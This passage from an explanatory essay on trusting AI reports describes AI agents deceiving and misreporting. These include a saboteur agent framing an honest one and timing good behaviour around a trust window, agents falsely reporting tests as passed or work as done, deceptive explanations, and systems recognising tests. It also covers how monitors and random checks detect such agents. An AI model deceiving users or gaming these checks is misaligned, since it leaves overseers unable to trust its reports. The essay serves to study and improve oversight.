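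In their experiment, six agents negotiated a budget of $50,000 over twelve rounds. All six ran on the same language model, but one had the role of saboteur. The system looked for it in three steps:

1. A language classifier scored how far each statement supported or contradicted "the budget is fair".
2. For each agent, the system used these scores to set a lower and an upper limit on how true the claim could be according to that agent. If an agent kept changing sides, the lower limit rose above the upper one, which no consistent position allows.
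3. Training reduced everyone's trust in agents with inconsistent limits. The system then named the least trusted agent as the saboteur.

For comparison, Sulc and Naddour gave the transcript to the same language model and asked it to name the saboteur. They also tried the classifier's scores alone, without the limits or the matrix. Each method had 15 attempts at each of three scenarios, using five different language models:

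| What the saboteur did | Language model as judge | Full system | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly contradicted itself | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Changed position politely, while an honest agent was loud | 3 | 12 | 13 |
| Inserted text to frame an honest agent | 5 | 15 | 15 |

The full system did much better than the judge in the last two scenarios, but the classifier alone did just as well. Sulc and Naddour conclude that the improvement came from the classifier, not the modal layer. They think the layer contributes the matrix, which shows which agents the system distrusts and which statements caused the distrust. They also credit the layer with protecting agents from being framed, because what one agent says about another cannot lower the other's score. That protection may come more from scoring each agent separately, since the classifier alone also caught the saboteur in all 15 attempts.

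The matrix's response to a change of behaviour depends on a setting that h chooses. In one run, the saboteur began to support the budget in round 9. Trust in it stayed near zero under the default setting but returned when the system considered only the last four rounds. Considering only recent rounds would help a saboteur that behaved well for a few rounds before its next attack.

A bigger limitation for the developer is that the system measures whether an agent's position is consistent, not whether it is true. An agent that says "all tests passed" in every round never contradicts itself, so it would keep the others' trust even if every test had failed.

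## How people rely on AI reports, and what the logics recommend

So far the developer h has treated the coding agent's reports as an ideal reasoner would. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how real people respond to AI answers that may be false. These experiments partly test three habits that follow from the logics: limiting trust to a topic, lowering trust after catching an error, and telling honest mistakes from lies.

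### Advisers that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with advisers whose accuracy they controlled. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of these questions with a language model, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

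The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer at the end of the fifth conversation. "Feedback" means they learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Fifth question | Feedback? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about (123 students) | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about (128 students) | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
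| One the participant had confidently got right (106 students) | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently got right (97 students) | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people got feedback, they lowered their trust after errors, but often not by enough. Under the counting rule from the reputation game, a stranger that gets four answers wrong and none right has a reputation of 1/6, so its next answer is probably wrong. On a two-choice question, h therefore has a reason to keep h's own answer, however unsure h is. Yet 61% of the students in the first row switched to the answer of an adviser that had just been wrong four times, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

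Participants seemed to do worse without feedback, but their trust was partly reasonable by the standards of the logics. Each adviser had agreed with the participant on two confident answers and disagreed on two others. A participant who judged the adviser only by those answers therefore had the same evidence whether it was always right or always wrong. The conversations gave some further evidence. When the adviser argued against them in the second experiment, participants adopted 83% of the always-right adviser's true answers but only 53% of the always-wrong adviser's false ones. In the probability calculation with the truthful source and the constant liar, an implausible claim lowers h's trust even if nobody confirms that it is false. Participants with the always-wrong adviser resisted some of its false claims but then trusted it as much as before.

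In the fourth experiment, some of the 386 participants acted as advisers. People ended up agreeing with AI advisers in 83% of conversations and with human ones in 65%. The AI advisers did just as well in first conversations where they disagreed with the participant, before they had any track record. So people began with high trust, much as non-reductionists about testimony would permit, and errors then reduced it. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for accuracy, and each person had only five short conversations, so behaviour might differ over months of use or with higher stakes.

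Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) give a different view of caught errors in *Babysitting AI Agents*, which asked 73 people experienced in delegating work to AI agents to rate descriptions of failures on five-point scales. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious than did people who only thought it plausible, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. The survey recruited frequent users and would have missed anyone who gave up on agents after a bad failure, so it doesn't show that errors leave trust intact.

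### Whether trust stays within a topic

Trust partitions let h rely on a source for one subject and ignore it on another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people do this with a single AI assistant. Their 240 participants used it for three tasks of ten questions each. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30% for finding grammatical errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after every question and then estimated the assistant's chance of getting the next one right.

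People treated the tasks as related, but not as a single topic. If someone's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. A user who finished at 80% rather than 40% would start the next task 12 to 16 points more confident.

Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over between tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, since a user who doesn't know how the tasks are related has some reason to expect a system that does well on one to do well on another. The slow correction that followed is harder to defend. The researchers used participants' own statements of how much one right or wrong answer would change their estimates to calculate the change that Bayes' rule required. Within each task, estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half that far. A user can therefore notice errors and still rely on the system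 for too long.

Telling people about a model's weak subjects helps only partly, and a topic is useful to h only if h can tell which questions belong to it. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports that users who were taught where a model tended to succeed and fail became better at predicting failures mainly on the subjects that the descriptions named. On questions about moral scenarios, the number of failures they predicted fell from 16 to 3, perhaps because they applied a description of the model's strengths to questions it did not fit.

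### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight hard yes-or-no and similar two-choice questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants never learned which. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both or neither. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

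| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

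Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. In the logics, an explanation is another thing s has told h, so unless h can check it, it depends on the same sincerity and competence as the answer. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an earlier experiment with 1,192 participants, in which deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones.

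Sources alone made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and offered sources, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that difference may come from other differences between people who open links and people who don't. The links were real and mostly accurate, whereas a deceptive source could choose pages that support its claim.

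The best format also depends on how accurate the system is. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been 74% with all three elements and 69% with just the answer and sources.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. An ideal reasoner who accepts those two figures must reject the answer, because Brazil's share is only about half. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers did not add the contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for part of this gap.

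### Mistake or lie

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, all the false answers were deliberate in the sense that the researchers had told the model to argue for them. Participants later rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. When the adviser was always wrong and participants received feedback, the average ratings were 5.7 for error and 5.9 for instruction to mislead.

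The record gave them some reason to suspect deception. An adviser who guesses gets all four two-choice questions wrong one time in 16, while one told to mislead does so every time. But an adviser who shares common misconceptions may also get all four wrong. The experiments included no honestly mistaken adviser, so they don't show whether people with better evidence could tell one from a deceptive adviser.

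People seem more likely to see error than deceit in an AI system. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants responded to an AI system that suggested increasingly fantastical holidays. Eleven called its statements untrue or absurd, while five spoke of lying or misleading. Seeing error is reasonable here, because the example contains little evidence of an intention to deceive.

None of these experiments tests whether people respond differently to lies and honest mistakes. In Amgoud and Demolombe's system, only a lie casts doubt on the source's sincerity about other subjects. To test whether people reason this way, researchers would need to have participants catch one adviser lying about physics and another making an honest mistake about it, then measure how much participants trust each adviser about history.

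### What h should do with a report

The most useful step is to divide a report into claims, such as "the tests passed" and "the work is done", and ask what s was in a position to know about each. h should also ask whether s, like the ferry owner's brother, has more reason to give one answer than the other.

If the claim matters, h needs a second source that does not share the first one's weaknesses, which rules out a copy of the same model. A page that s cites is a better check if h opens it, but s still chose the page. It is better still for h to look for evidence without s's help, for instance by running the program.

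Finally, h should make some checks that s cannot anticipate. Suppose a report contains 20 claims, two of them false. If h checks three at random, the chance of finding a false one is 28%, and if h checks ten, it is 76%. If s knows in advance which claims h will check, s can make sure those are true, and the chance falls to zero. Random checks also catch honest mistakes, so h can check at random without first deciding whether s might be lying.

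Waiting for something to look wrong is unreliable. Mittal and colleagues found that users tended to rate the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. False reports of what an agent had done were among the failures rated both serious and hard to notice. Users often responded to these reports by checking the work themselves. For example, after an agent went beyond its task, one participant began to inspect every change to the code instead of trusting the agent's summary.

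When h finds a false claim, the next step depends on whether s made a mistake or lied. A mistake is a reason to stop relying on s for that topic, and a lie is a reason to check s's claims on other topics too. If h can't tell which it was, checking the other topics is safer, though it takes more time.

### A proof that a machine has checked

In mathematics, h can sometimes rely on a result without trusting that the source is sincere. Lean is a programming language in which people write proofs that a computer can check step by step. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand.

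As Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, having found it with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, and that they certified it the next day after several independent checks. They did not need to know whether Claude believes what it writes. The argument for accepting the result has a different form from the one at the bridge:

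1. The checker accepted a proof of the formal statement F.
2. If the checker accepts a proof of F, then F follows from Lean's axioms, which are true.
3. F says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
4. So the Riemann hypothesis is true.

Most people have not run the checker, so they accept the first premise on testimony. But anyone with the files and enough computing power can repeat the check, so a false certificate is easy to expose. The second premise is an assumption of validity about the checker. A fault in the checker's code or in the computer could make this premise false, but repeating the check with separately written programs reduces that risk.

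The third premise needs human judgement. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, have real part one half. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added a formal version of it to Mathlib, Lean's main library. To judge such a version, a reader has to understand the definitions behind it. Lean gives many functions a value where mathematicians leave them undefined (1/0 is 0, for instance), so a formal statement can differ from the intended one in ways that are easy to miss.

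An undated thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* shows how this can go wrong. Someone who had earlier claimed a formalisation of the hypothesis admitted to having misunderstood how Lean handles restrictions on a function's domain, then announced a new version without axioms or placeholders. Both matter because a placeholder lets Lean accept a file with a gap in the proof, and an extra axiom can assume the conclusion.

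Checking the statement is still far easier than reading 17 million lines. The same method can work for software if h can write down precisely what the program should do and s can prove that it does so. The risk is then that the specification differs from what h wanted, rather than that the program passes its tests but doesn't work properly. Such a proof can't establish an empirical claim, such as that a bridge is open.

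### Reasons that someone else can test

Outside mathematics, a source can still give h something to check. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that an AI agent record, for each important choice, the conditions under which it would have chosen differently, in a form that a third party can test. Suppose an agent finds two conflicting versions of a file and reports "I kept the newer one". That may be an honest account or just a way to avoid further questions. If the agent adds that the older version still refers to a service that no longer exists, h can look for the reference, and an invented reason may fail that check.

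In the river example, the corresponding report would be "The bridge is closed because there is a barrier across the road. If the barrier were gone, I would say the bridge was open." Another traveller could check the barrier without forming any opinion of s.

Lumbroso suggests recording the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the agent's confidence and what would overturn the choice. To test a record, a second reader uses it to predict what the agent will do when the circumstances change. The test doesn't require deciding whether the agent has beliefs, because the prediction concerns only its behaviour. Another convention requires every completion report to list what the agent did not verify. Recorded reasons also help when one agent supervises another, because h can examine the original reason instead of trusting everyone who passed on an approval, as long as nobody has altered the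 record. Lumbroso presents the three examples of delegation as illustrations and ran no comparison with other methods, so we don't yet know how well the proposal works.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, make a broader proposal for AI systems that pursue and spread knowledge with little human input. They want such systems to demonstrate their competence, be open to falsification and behave in epistemically virtuous ways. They would support this with technical records of where information came from and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience. They leave aside whether AI systems can have justified beliefs, but cite the view that a system's output can be justified if the system reliably tracks the truth. In the terms used here, this view supports relying on validity without sincerity. Demonstrated competence is weak evidence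 of validity if a system can recognise that it is being tested, so openness to falsification matters more when the source may deceive.

### Whether ordinary users can reason like this

Few people will make a table of possible worlds before acting on a chatbot's answer. The logics assume that h sees every consequence of h's beliefs, while many participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment did not open a link. Knowledge of the subject may not help much either. Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the adviser, though people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly better.

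One reply is that the logics set a standard for judging habits, and that h can follow a good habit without knowing the logic behind it. Opening the source before acting on the answer, for example, is an easy habit to remember. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often skipped reading the task and copied whole paragraphs, while the others first made sure they understood the task. The study does not show that teaching these habits would protect people, but none of them requires formal reasoning.

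Designers can also make the reasoning easier. Feedback clearly helped the students who dealt with an adviser that was always wrong. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agent software should show screenshots or short replays of what the agent did, and Biswas and colleagues suggest separate reliability figures for different tasks. This evidence has to come from something other than the agent s, because reliability figures that s supplies about itself are another report from s.

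Third, h can leave the checking to other people, as most people who accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis have done. This is reasonable when many people can repeat a check and some of them would gain by exposing a mistake. The developer with a private program has no such community. If nobody else will run the tests, h has to run some of them or accept the risk that the report is false.
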